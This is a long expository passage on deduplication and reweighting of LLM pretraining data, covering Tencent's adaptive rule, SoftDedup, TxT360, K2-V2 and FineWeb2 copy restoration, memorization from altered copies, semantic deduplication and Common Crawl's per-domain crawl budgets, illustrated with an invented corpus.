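As the number of copies, C, grows, the average number that survive rises at first and then falls. With 100 shards, 100 copies leave 37 on average, 500 leave about 3, and 1,000 usually leave none. Enough copying can therefore erase a text from the corpus, which no other rule described here can do. These figures assume that copies are assigned to shards at random. If engineers made each snapshot a shard, a page that appeared once per snapshot would never share a shard with another copy of itself, so all its copies would survive.

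Wang and colleagues liked the general shape of this curve, though nobody chose it. They had removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus, split the rest into lines and sentences, and inspected samples of what still recurred. Passages with many copies were mostly website templates, navigation menus, copyright notices and advertisements, while those with few were more often ordinary paragraphs, quotations and local reposts. They wanted to keep more copies of the second kind, as the shard formula does.

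So they turned the accident into a rule. Their program cuts each document at paragraph, line and sentence boundaries, replaces the numbers in ordinary prose with placeholders, and counts every identical passage across the whole corpus. Shards no longer matter, and N becomes a setting that the engineers choose. They chose N = 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97. They also reduced the allowance for long passages, because a long identical passage is more likely to be a template or a straight copy. For a passage of L characters, with L below 512:

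> copies kept = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up

The limit is one copy for passages of 512 characters or more, roughly 85 English words. The next table applies the formula to several cases. Its second column gives the limit for very short passages, where the length term has no effect.

| Copies found | Kept, very short passage | Kept, 256 characters | Kept, 512 characters or more |
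|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of copies kept peaks when a passage has about 33 copies, and from 170 copies onward only one is kept, whatever the passage's length. Copying beyond the peak reduces a passage's weight, so this rule is stricter than a cap that only stops growth. In principle, someone who disliked a short passage with 33 copies could reduce the number kept from about a dozen to one by posting it another 137 times.

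The program deletes a stretch of text only if it is at least 100 characters long, to avoid leaving documents full of gaps. A 60-character slogan surrounded by unique text therefore survives in every document that contains it, however few copies the formula allows.

### Tencent's training runs

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu, which had 6.28 trillion tokens by their count. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each version of the corpus for 295 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

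| Treatment of FineWeb-Edu | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole documents | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays within shards | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the adaptive rule | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |
| The adaptive rule alone | Not reported | 52.92 |

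Document-level MinHash removed five sixths of the corpus and lowered the average score by less than 0.4 points. This suggests that a developer could change weight shares drastically with little effect on these scores. Hugging Face likewise found no difference on the same dataset.

The adaptive rule is best compared with keeping one copy of each passage, since both used the same method to find duplicates. The adaptive rule averaged 0.76 points higher across eight benchmarks, but more than half of that gap comes from one benchmark of factual questions, Natural Questions, where it scored 28.14 against 24.32. Keeping one copy did better on two of the other seven. The adaptive rule's lead over suffix arrays is only 0.11 points, which could easily be noise, since Wang and colleagues give one score per version and no margin of error.

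The runs were also short relative to the corpus. A sample of 295 billion tokens is 4.7% of 6.28 trillion, so a text with 20 copies would appear about once. The models were trained on different mixtures, but most texts would have been repeated little in any of them, so the scores provide little evidence about the harm repetition does.

A second test, on web pages containing code, gave a bigger gain, from 37.98 to 41.40 on a different set of benchmarks, while the corpus shrank by only a tenth. The baseline had no further deduplication, so the result supports removing repeated passages but doesn't show that the adaptive allowance is better than keeping one copy.

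### Lower weight instead of deletion

A developer can also keep every copy and reduce w, the weight of its tokens. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this without looking for copies. It trains a simple statistical model to predict each token from the three before it, then uses the model to compute how probable each document is. A document's "commonness" is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so its length doesn't affect the result. If 500 sites carry a press release, each of its four-token sequences occurs at least 500 times, so the model assigns its tokens high probabilities and the release scores as common.

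The next step sorts all documents by commonness and cuts the list into 20 segments. Documents in more common segments are less likely to enter the training data. In the main experiments, the rarest segment had about ten times the sampling weight of the most common one.

He et al. trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens from RedPajama, a web corpus with only light deduplication. Average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.78% without reweighting the documents and 38.55% with it. A model trained on SlimPajama, which is RedPajama deduplicated with MinHash, scored 37.38%. On corpora that had already been strictly deduplicated, models trained with reweighting needed 26% to 39% fewer training steps to predict test text as well as models trained without it.

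The comparison with MinHash isn't entirely fair, because SlimPajama's builders also removed short documents. MinHash did better than He and colleagues' method on two of the three tasks that test recall of facts with trivia or web questions, and worse on most others. He and colleagues did not test larger models. Still, their method beat the untreated corpus on all 12 tasks, which is better evidence for it than a gain of a few tenths of a point would be.

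This weighting limits copying only weakly. The lowest weight is a tenth of the highest, so 500 copies of the press release would still count as much as 50 copies of a text in the rarest segment. Once the release is in the lowest-weighted segment, another 500 copies would double its total weight.

On the other hand, the method can affect texts that no matching rule would put in a cluster. A campaign that rewords its message 2,000 times but keeps the same stock phrases would probably score as fairly common and lose some weight. So would an essayist who writes in plain, conventional phrases and has never copied anyone, because the score measures how ordinary the wording is, and copying is only one reason wording can be ordinary.

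### Putting copies back

Several recent corpora strictly remove duplicates, then partly restore them. The developer keeps one copy of each text, records how many there were, and uses that number to decide how often the model should see the text. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) introduced such a corpus in *TxT360* and claim that the version with restored copies, which has more than 15 trillion tokens, beats FineWeb on several key metrics. K2-V2's web data is based on TxT360.

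*K2-V2* gives the weights for web pages:

| Copies found | Times repeated in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

The engineers picked these numbers by judgment, guided by some small experiments. They made the steps coarse on purpose because they regard the number of copies as only an indirect sign of quality.

This strongly caps the weight of heavily copied text. A template with 100,000 copies has ten times the weight of a text with one copy, and further copies add no weight. Web text with more than 1,000 copies, including the question-and-answer material generated from it, makes up less than 0.01% of the final training mix. Text with 2 to 5 copies makes up about 25%.

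The rule can also increase the weight of texts with few copies. A text with two copies enters training three times, once more than if the developer had removed nothing. A blogger whose posts the crawler had found only once could therefore triple their weight by putting them all on a second site. In the invented corpus, with the other texts unchanged, this would raise the blogger's share from about 28% to about 54%. On the real web the gain would usually be smaller, because repeated crawls have already produced copies of most pages that stay online.

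*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes Hugging Face's corpus for languages other than English, raises two objections to these weights. The number of copies of a text depends on the size of the corpus, so thresholds that suit English won't suit a language with far less text. The rule also repeats the most-copied texts the most, and these tend to be of lower quality.

*FineWeb2* instead bases the number of copies on its quality filters. It measures the share of documents the filters reject at each cluster size. The size with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, every size with a rate above the overall average gets 1, and the rest fall in between. In French, the rejection rates are U-shaped, above average for texts that occur once and for the most repeated 0.1%, and lower for those in the middle. Most of the other languages the team checked show a similar pattern, and results from test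 models trained on different cluster sizes closely matched it. Restoring copies this way generally improved the models, including in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a compromise for a corpus of European Portuguese, in which weights rise with cluster size but stop rising for very large clusters, which the builders take to be spam or boilerplate. They store the weights beside the text and let each user decide whether to apply them, so the cap on a text isn't fixed until someone trains a model.

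### The press release under each rule

The invented corpus shows how much the rules differ when they use the same matching. The release has 500 copies in a single snapshot, every other text has one copy, and matching finds all of them. For SoftDedup, the table assumes the most severe case, in which the release is in the most common segment and everything else is in the rarest.

| Rule | Weight of the release, in copies | Share of the corpus | Added by 500 more copies |
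|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 500 | 10% | 500 |
| SoftDedup | 50 | 1.1% | 50 |
| FineWeb2's weights | 1 to 10 | 0.02% to 0.22% | Depends on the filters |
| K2-V2's weights | 8 | 0.18% | 0 |
| Tencent's adaptive rule | 1 | 0.02% | 0 |
| One per snapshot | 1 | 0.02% | 0 |
| One per corpus | 1 | 0.02% | 0 |

The last two rows are equal only because the example has one snapshot. If the release stayed online for 50 snapshots and every other text for only one, the FineWeb rule would give the release the weight of 50 copies and a share of 1.1%.

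### Whether a repost is an endorsement

All of these rules except "no removal" discount copies. One argument against doing so is that a pretrained model is supposed to learn the distribution of text that people publish, and someone who reposts an essay has chosen to publish those words. Suppose 500 people agree with an essay. If each writes a version in their own words, all 500 versions stay in the corpus, but if each reposts the original, keep-one deletes 499 of the copies. On this view, deduplication gives the reposters too little weight for the same opinion, and they may be people who lack the time or skill to write their own essay.

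Penedo and colleagues recount that OpenAI used endorsement to select GPT-2's training data, taking web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of net approval. Karma above that threshold didn't increase a page's weight, so a page linked in a post with thousands of karma counted no more than one linked in a post with three.

The argument is strongest for copies that come from separate choices. American newspaper editors received far more wire stories than they could fit on the front page, so the 32 million printings that Silcock and colleagues found are a record of what those editors thought important. Reducing each story to one copy discards that record. An open letter that 500 organizations each post on their own site is similar.

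Under automatic syndication, a site that subscribes to a feed reprints whatever arrives, and perhaps nobody there reads it. The owner made one decision, to subscribe, but each reprinted article is counted as if it were a new decision. Hugging Face also attributes duplicates to mirrors of whole websites and to the crawler itself, which can save a page twice because two links lead to it, even though nobody reposted it.

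Templates are a worse problem for the argument, because they dominate the largest clusters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists the eight largest that its builders found, each with hundreds of thousands of documents. One is a notice that a file contains links to other site maps. Another is an accessibility notice from online shops, explaining that a company with a million items on sale can't record a spoken description of each. *K2-V2* likewise reports that clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions. Businesses chose to publish these words, but mainly for legal or technical reasons. Counting every copy would give the accessibility notice more weight than almost any essay.

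Someone can also post their own text on 500 domains they own, so that the 500 copies express one person's opinion. The resulting cluster is the same size as one whose copies have 500 different owners. Posting the copies costs little, and the cost would fall further relative to the benefit if developers were known to count copies in full.

Some evidence does suggest that the number of copies is related to quality. Long-lived pages did better in the FineWeb experiment, and *K2-V2* calls the number of years a document persists a simple but effective sign of quality. For its published mix, dividing the shares by the weights in the table above suggests that about half of the text in the high-quality web selection had been found only once, compared with about three quarters of the remaining web text.

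This supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. A page persists mostly because its own publisher keeps it online, which is hardly an endorsement by others. The cluster sizes in *K2-V2* and *FineWeb2* combine repeated crawls of one page with reposts on other sites, so neither paper can show that reposts in particular are a sign of quality. And "quality" here means that a text passes filters or raises benchmark scores, and a text can do both even if nobody agrees with it.

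Quality can be measured more directly than by counting duplicates. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that setting the number of repetitions of each document with a quality classifier, a model trained to judge text, works better than relying on duplicate counts alone. The remaining reason to count reposts is representation, which benchmark scores do not measure.

If the aim is representation, the weight should depend on the number of independent reposters rather than the number of copies. Even then, the added weight goes to the original author's words. Five hundred reposts of an 800-token press release add 400,000 tokens of the company's prose, whereas 500 people who each wrote "I agree" under it would add perhaps 1,500 tokens. K2-V2's weights reduce this effect by giving the release 8 copies instead of 500. That discount is plausible if the reposters are 500 separate editors,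 but one company with 500 domains would get the same 8 copies.

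## Repeated, reworded and translated text as the model sees it

A keep-one rule removes 499 of the press release's 500 copies but none of the campaign's 2,000 reworded messages. How much this matters depends on how the extra texts affect the model, which can't be determined from their share of the training weight alone.

### What an extra copy adds

The best-studied effect of copying is memorization, in which a model retains a particular passage. Researchers test for it by giving the model the start of a passage to see whether it continues word for word, or by checking whether it predicts the passage unusually well. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) and Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that models are more likely to memorize a passage when the training data contains more copies of it. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the effect "large and immediate". It adds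 that models memorize some passages with few or no duplicates, so keeping only one copy of everything reduces memorization but doesn't end it.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) added a different invented 100-token passage to each of 100 public-domain books and trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the result. They then tested whether the model's predictions could distinguish the inserted passages from similar ones it had never trained on. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random inserted passage as more likely to have been in the training data than a random new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.59 with one copy of each passage and 0.90 with ten.

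### What repetition costs the model

Repetition can also make a model learn less from the rest of its data. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small fraction of the training data many times and found that the models got worse at predicting new text. They expressed the damage as a loss of parameters because a damaged model performed like a smaller one. But they gave every model the same number of training tokens, which was far too many for the small models and too few for the large ones.

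In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with token budgets that grew with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. At the standard budget of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens.

In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The other 10% came from a separate pool of documents, all repeated the same number of times. The pool was smaller when the documents were repeated more, which kept the repeated share at 10%. For the largest model, the pool could be 69 million tokens repeated ten times or 690,000 tokens repeated a thousand times.

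The damage was greatest when a pool of intermediate size was repeated an intermediate number of times. For the largest model, the peak came at about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool, and for the smallest, at about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool. A model can memorize a tiny pool without using much of its capacity, and repeating a large pool a few times hardly distorts what it learns. In the middle range, the pool strongly affects training but is too large to memorize without harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, which suggests that it isn't specific to language models.

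The highest loss in each series of runs was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so closing a gap of a few percent takes much more computation. In the worst case at the standard budget, the largest model was no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation, and the smallest was no better than one trained on 81%. These two figures are rough because the conversion from loss to computation relies on a curve fitted to only six runs.

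As models grew, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion. Extending the fitted trend to 7 billion parameters would put that number at about eight, which is within the range that K2-V2's weights allow. But a model that size is 20 times the size of the largest one tested, and the paper warns against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. It also cites earlier work in which repeating an entire corpus up to about four times did almost no harm.

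No single author is likely to cause this kind of damage. The press release's 500 copies would make up about 0.006% of the largest model's training tokens. But the total damage from repetition gives developers a reason to remove copies even if they don't care how much weight any author has.

### Copies with some of the words changed

Many of the copies that matching misses have small changes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much one of these adds to memorization compared with an exact copy:

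1. They generated 100-token passages and made several altered versions of each.
2. They trained an existing model further on data that included the originals and the altered versions.
3. They measured how well the model recognized the originals.
4. They repeated the training with exact copies instead, to find how many of these produced the same level of recognition.
5. They used the result to express the effect of one altered version as a fraction of an exact copy's effect.

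A value of 1 means an altered version adds as much as an exact copy, and 0 means it adds nothing. The first two rows of the table cover four open models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. The other rows cover only one of these models, GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Altered version of a 100-token passage | Effect relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
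| 1 random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| Blocks shuffled, reversing the order of 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The first row can be compared with the earlier pair of 300-word pages with 30 scattered changes, which FineWeb's rule would almost never match. If the result for 100-token passages also holds for these longer pages, the second page would add about three fifths as much memorization as an exact copy.

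The rule that removes repeated runs of 50 tokens has a similar weakness. In a 2024 experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced four tokens in each copy of a passage, and the score for ten copies fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. When they spaced the four changes evenly, the score was about the same, and the copies no longer shared a run long enough for the rule to remove. They were designing hidden passages to help writers detect whether a developer had trained on their work, but a campaign could vary a slogan in the same way.

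Altered copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, even though the corpus had already been deduplicated at the document level. They estimated that each sequence had, on average, another 4,000 versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing repeated 50-token runs would still leave about 6,000 versions within 30 edits. These estimates come from scanning 5% of the corpus for variants of text already known to be heavily copied, so they don't describe ordinary prose. One example of such text is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which are almost identical apart from the name and a few facts.

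### Paraphrases

In these experiments, memorization depended mainly on shared wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases had the largest effect and also shared the most wording with the original, an average of 29 four-token sequences compared with 8 for Llama-3-8B's. Meaning made some difference. With ten tokens replaced, an altered version had an effect of 0.65 if the new tokens suited the context and 0.54 if they were random. But replacing fifteen tokens with suitable ones lowered the effect to 0.52.

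A paraphrase is therefore a poor substitute for an exact copy, unless the developer removes exact copies. If the campaign posted its message 2,000 times word for word, a keep-one rule would leave one copy. If it instead posted 2,000 paraphrases and matching missed them all, they would affect the model's memory of the original wording as much as 260 to 680 exact copies would, assuming the rates in the table hold for that many paraphrases.

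The people running the campaign probably want the model to repeat their claim, whatever the wording. A test of whether a model recognizes one passage doesn't measure whether it repeats the claim. Shilov and colleagues also note that they used fairly small models and added the passages after the original training, and that larger models trained from scratch might retain more of the meaning.

### Gradients and meaning

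Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) used gradients to study this question in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. The gradient of the loss on a text determines how training on that text would change each of the model's parameters. If two texts' gradients point the same way, training on either text changes the parameters in the same direction. The usual measure of this agreement is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

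Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu and made several versions of each. Some versions had 5% of their words deleted, 5% of their characters replaced or every other letter capitalized. Others were machine translations into Chinese, French and German. They then compared each document's gradient with those of its altered versions and of unrelated English documents.

In weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English text, and sometimes further from it. The gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalization. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated texts were. The same change occurred during training, and it came earlier in larger models.

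The paper includes a simple model of this effect, which also shows what it could mean for the campaign. It first subtracts the average gradient of all texts, then divides what remains of each text's gradient into a part that comes from its meaning and a part peculiar to its wording. Let ρ be the fraction of the squared length that comes from meaning. If n texts have the same meaning, and each gradient has length 1, the length of their sum can be worked out as follows:

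1. Each text contributes 1 to the squared length of the sum, for a total of n.
2. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different texts contributes ρ, because only the shared part of their gradients lines up.
3. The squared length is therefore n + n(n − 1)ρ on average, and the length is roughly the square root of that.

The next table applies this to the campaign's 2,000 texts. The values of ρ are illustrative, not measurements.

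| ρ | Combined effect of 2,000 texts, relative to one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 634 |
| 0.5 | 1,415 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 2,000 |

The campaign has 600,000 tokens in every row, so its weight doesn't change. When ρ is 0, the texts' effects point in unrelated directions, and the 45 is what remains after most of them cancel. As ρ rises, the effects align more closely. A rule that compares wording would cut the exact copies in the last row to a single text but leave the campaign untouched in the other three rows.

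The same matching rule would therefore limit repetition of a message less effectively as models become more capable. It would still limit repetition of a string, but altered versions of the string would come closer to having the effect of exact copies. The calculation describes a single moment in training and probably overstates the total effect, because further versions produce smaller gradients once the model has learned to predict the message.

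This conclusion is an inference from the direction of gradients. Neither Kazdan and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues tested how often a model outputs a claim after training on many versions of it. Their results are compatible, because a model could learn what the paraphrases have in common without being able to reproduce any of them.

### Close neighbors in a large corpus

To study how much reworded text a corpus contains, Kazdan and colleagues embedded all 192 million documents of the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how close each document's embedding was to its nearest neighbor.

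Neighboring documents get closer together in larger samples by chance alone. Up to about a million documents, the average distance between neighbors shrank steadily, as simple geometry predicts. Above ten million it shrank much faster, even though the corpus had already undergone surface deduplication. In a corpus of 44 million documents written by language models, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that sample size.

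Part of the sudden change may be due to sampling. Suppose a document has one close twin among the 192 million. A sample that includes the document has about a 0.5% chance of including its twin at one million documents, 5% at ten million and 52% at 100 million. Most twins would therefore appear only in the largest samples, even if the share of documents that have one stays the same. In a corpus of 44 million, the same effect would appear in samples about a quarter the size, which could explain some of the difference for synthetic text.

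The result shows that many close pairs remain after surface deduplication. It is weaker evidence that they would become more common as developers crawl more of the web. It also doesn't show how many of the pairs are reprints that MinHash missed, how many come from one author rewording a message, and how many come from people writing independently about the same thing.

Kazdan and colleagues also trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on random draws from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. With a small pool, small models did about as well as their usual scaling trend predicted, but larger models did worse than predicted, and the gap grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested a repetitive corpus only on small models could miss the problem.

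However, Kazdan and colleagues used exact copies in this experiment as a worst-case substitute for reworded duplicates, because models capable enough to recognize reworded duplicates were too expensive to train. The experiment also isn't independent of the repetition study by Chudnovsky and colleagues, which has many of the same authors and used the same corpus and range of model sizes.

### Removing texts by meaning

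Developers can also use embeddings to remove texts that say nearly the same thing. Abbas and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as SemDeDup, short for semantic deduplication. Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, added a second stage and tested the result on language models at Meta. Their corpus was a filtered version of Common Crawl from which they had already removed near-duplicates with MinHash. The procedure has five steps:

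1. Run each document through a small language model, here one with 125 million parameters, and save its internal representation of the last token as the document's embedding.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest of a set number of centers. This avoids comparing every document with every other.
3. Within each cluster, remove documents that lie closer to another than a chosen distance, keeping 75% of the corpus. This is the SemDeDup stage.
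4. Cluster the remaining documents again, because dense groups of duplicates had distorted the first set of clusters.
5. Remove the documents nearest to each cluster's center, which are the most typical of their group, until the corpus reaches the desired size.

In their main test, Tirumala and colleagues kept a quarter of the documents. They started with about four times as much text as they needed, so both the selected text and a random sample could supply 100 billion tokens. On non-web text and instructions, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text needed about 20% fewer training steps to match the final performance of one trained on the random sample. The model trained on the selected text also had 2% higher average accuracy on 16 language tasks.

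Embedding 400 billion tokens took about 888 GPU hours, and clustering took about a day on a machine with 96 CPU cores. The faster training saved about 4,300 GPU hours, for a net saving of about 3,400. At the same rate, embedding a corpus as large as Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens would take about 53,000 GPU hours.

The model trained on selected text was worse at predicting ordinary web pages, including held-out pages from the same corpus. Tirumala and colleagues found that many of these pages lay close to the training data, in the crowded regions that the method had thinned out. They argue that such pages are a poor test of whether a model generalizes, and performance on them was slightly negatively correlated with performance on other tasks. But if the aim is for a model to reflect what people write, this is a real loss, because the method is designed to make common kinds of text less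 common.

Semantic deduplication caps the combined weight of documents with similar meanings. If the corpus shrinks to a quarter of its size, an author with unusual subjects or opinions may keep every document, which would quadruple that author's share. An author who writes about a popular subject in a conventional way would lose share when near neighbors are removed, and again when typical documents are removed later.

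### The four contributors after semantic deduplication

Suppose a developer cuts the press release to one copy and then applies semantic deduplication to the invented corpus. The program detects that the campaign's 2,000 texts share one message and keeps one of them, which has 300 tokens. It treats all the essays and all the blogger's posts as different in meaning, and the developer does not go on to remove typical documents.

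| Contributor | Tokens before | Share before | Tokens after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 essayists | 2,000,000 | 55.5% | 2,000,000 | 66.6% |
| One blogger | 1,000,000 | 27.8% | 1,000,000 | 33.3% |
| One press release | 800 | 0.02% | 800 | 0.03% |
| One campaign | 600,000 | 16.7% | 300 | 0.01% |

The campaign has lost almost all its weight, and the blogger has gained another 5.5 percentage points without writing anything.

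Finding all 2,000 texts is a generous assumption. Tirumala and colleagues inspected dense clusters by hand and gave the example of a set of Nike shoe advertisements generated from one template, which is much easier to detect than a message written afresh each time. A small embedding model might also separate versions that are worded very differently or written in different languages. A looser distance threshold would catch more of them but would also merge more texts that merely resemble one another.

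That could include texts by people who agree with each other. Suppose 200 of the essayists independently reach the same conclusion for much the same reasons, and their essays are as close together as the campaign's messages. The program would keep one essay and delete the other 199. The 200 writers' combined share of the corpus would fall from 13.3% to 0.08%, while the blogger's would rise to 38.4%.

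Exact copying is evidence that texts have a common source. Similar meaning is much weaker evidence, because people often reach the same opinion separately, especially when it is common or the facts clearly support it. To treat the 200 essayists differently from the campaign, a developer would need to know who wrote each text, and an embedding contains only the evidence of authorship found in the text itself.

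## Caps on websites and sources

A page's text rarely reveals who wrote it, but nearly every page in a web crawl has a URL that identifies its website. A developer who wanted to limit prolific authors could use the website as a rough substitute for the author and apply a per-domain cap, which limits the number of documents or tokens kept from any one site.

A cap can treat either a registered domain or a host as one site. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's registered domain is cmu.edu, and its computer science school uses the host cs.cmu.edu. A cap on registered domains gives the whole university one allowance, while a cap on hosts gives a separate allowance to each part of the university that has its own subdomain.

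### Caps, mixture weights and blocklists

Developers more often control sources with mixture weights, which set the share of a whole category, such as books, code or English web pages. Doubling the weight of code doubles the weight of every programmer's code, so someone who published a hundred times as much as a colleague still counts a hundred times as much. A fixed share does cap the category, because adding text to it only reduces the weight of the other text in it.

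If a category consists of a single website, its mixture weight sets that website's share of the training data, and developers normally use the weight to raise that share. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) gives Wikipedia and the research archive arXiv as examples of sources that developers add separately because they consider them high quality. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, developers most commonly repeat such sources one to five times. RefinedWeb's builders removed Wikipedia and arXiv from their crawl data because they expected users to add them back as separate sources. In the RedPajama corpus, arxiv.org supplies more than 12% of the documents, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

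Giving every website its own mixture weight would be impractical. *Organize the Web* (2025) counts the domains in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl and finds 18,500 with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer. The paper therefore sorts pages into a small number of broader groups instead of by website. By the same counts, a cap of 1,000 documents per domain would remove documents from only about one domain in 800.

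A blocklist sets a source's weight to zero. RefinedWeb's blocklist covers 4.6 million domains and targets fraudulent and adult sites. RefinedWeb reports that commonly used blocklists wrongly include some popular blogging platforms. Blocking a platform by mistake removes every writer on it, including those with a single post.

### Limits in published pipelines

Published pipelines rarely seem to include a per-site cap. RefinedWeb's table of processing steps does not list one. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde, does not mention one in its account of data filtering. Baack lists language selection, keyword rules, classifiers and deduplication as the usual ways to filter Common Crawl, but not a limit on the text from one site. Some developers may use a cap without publishing it.

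*Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler from IBM Research that collects text on one specialized subject and has explicit limits on the number of pages it fetches from each host. It fetches up to 500 pages to judge whether a host is useful, then up to 50,000 pages if it is. The limits are meant to save crawling capacity and keep the crawl on its subject, not to balance authors.

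### Common Crawl's page budgets

Common Crawl limits how many pages it fetches from each site, so developers who use its data inherit a cap even if they add none of their own. Baack reports that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, although some large companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and more recently OpenAI, also run their own crawlers.

Common Crawl limits how many pages each domain may contribute, because it finds far more addresses than it can visit. A typical crawl captures 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses. To set the limits, it ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which it describes as a measure of closeness to the structural core of the web. To calculate a site's score, take the number of links on the shortest path to it from each other site, divide 1 by each number, and add the results. Ten sites that link to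 it directly add 10 to its score, and a hundred sites two links away add 50.

Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a slide presentation by the archive's crawl engineer, gives the limits for 2022.

| Limit | Highest-ranked domains | Lowest-ranked and newly found domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pages per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Pages per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains per domain | 500,000 | 6 |

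The limits for domains between these extremes follow a logarithmic scale. In answer to questions from Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Nagel explained how the program then picks individual pages:

1. It starts with a score for the page, based on ranking signals.
2. It adds a little for each day since the crawler last fetched the page, and more if the crawler has never fetched it.
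3. It subtracts a little for each day since the address last turned up, and a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged on the last visit.
4. It discards pages whose score is below a threshold.
5. It sorts each site's remaining pages by score and takes them from the top until the site reaches its limit.

Common Crawl's crawler also waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host. A crawl takes about 14 days, so the crawler could fetch at most about 242,000 pages from one host. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, partly because the crawler tries not to overload their servers.

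These budgets cap how much a crawl takes from each website, but the highest allowance per domain is 35,000 times the lowest, so the cap is tightest on sites that few others link to. If the blogger in the invented corpus had just put 1,000 posts on a new domain, one crawl could take at most 800 of them. A blogger with many incoming links would have a higher limit and might lose no posts. Website owners have reason to raise their rank, and a post on Common Crawl's blog describes search-engine optimizers who connect the ranking with visibility in AI models.

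The limits also apply to each crawl separately. A page with a high score may appear in almost every snapshot, and under FineWeb's retention rule it gains weight each time. However, Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, which reduces the number of copies.

A spam network in 2017 shows how someone with many domains can get around such limits. Common Crawl ran into the network in its October crawl and later traced it to 300,000 domains with 2.25 billion hosts between them. The crawler had fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 of these domains, an average of 800 per domain, compared with about 137 for the other 26 million domains in the crawl. The spam still made up less than 2% of all pages, which suggests that the crawl's limits and ranking partly contained it. Common Crawl then limited the number of subdomains it visits per domain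 and blocked the worst networks it could detect.

### Pages the crawler does not reach

Data Scout gives an idea of how much text Common Crawl misses. In the main test, on mathematics, a language model divided the subject into 405 subtopics and wrote 4,816 search queries. The results led to 21,937 hosts, of which Garg and colleagues sampled 10,000. They found 1,146 hosts with at least 500 pages where at least 10% of the sampled pages were good educational mathematics. Crawling these hosts in full produced 9.56 million pages, so at most 191 of them can have reached the limit of 50,000 pages per host.

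Garg and colleagues looked up 1,000 of the pages in Common Crawl's index and found that 63.2% were in no snapshot. This included 3.3% on hosts that Common Crawl had never indexed and 59.9% on hosts it had indexed, some of which already had millions of addresses in the index. They conclude that Common Crawl finds the right sites but doesn't go deep enough into them. The test can't show how many of the missing pages were left out because of page budgets, since some site owners block Common Crawl's crawler and some pages may be too new.

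If a mathematician had 10,000 pages of notes on a little-known host, one Common Crawl snapshot could include at most 800 of them under the 2022 limits. If Data Scout accepted the host, all 10,000 could enter the corpus. Targeted crawls therefore loosen a limit that Common Crawl imposes for practical reasons, mainly for people and institutions that have published a lot.

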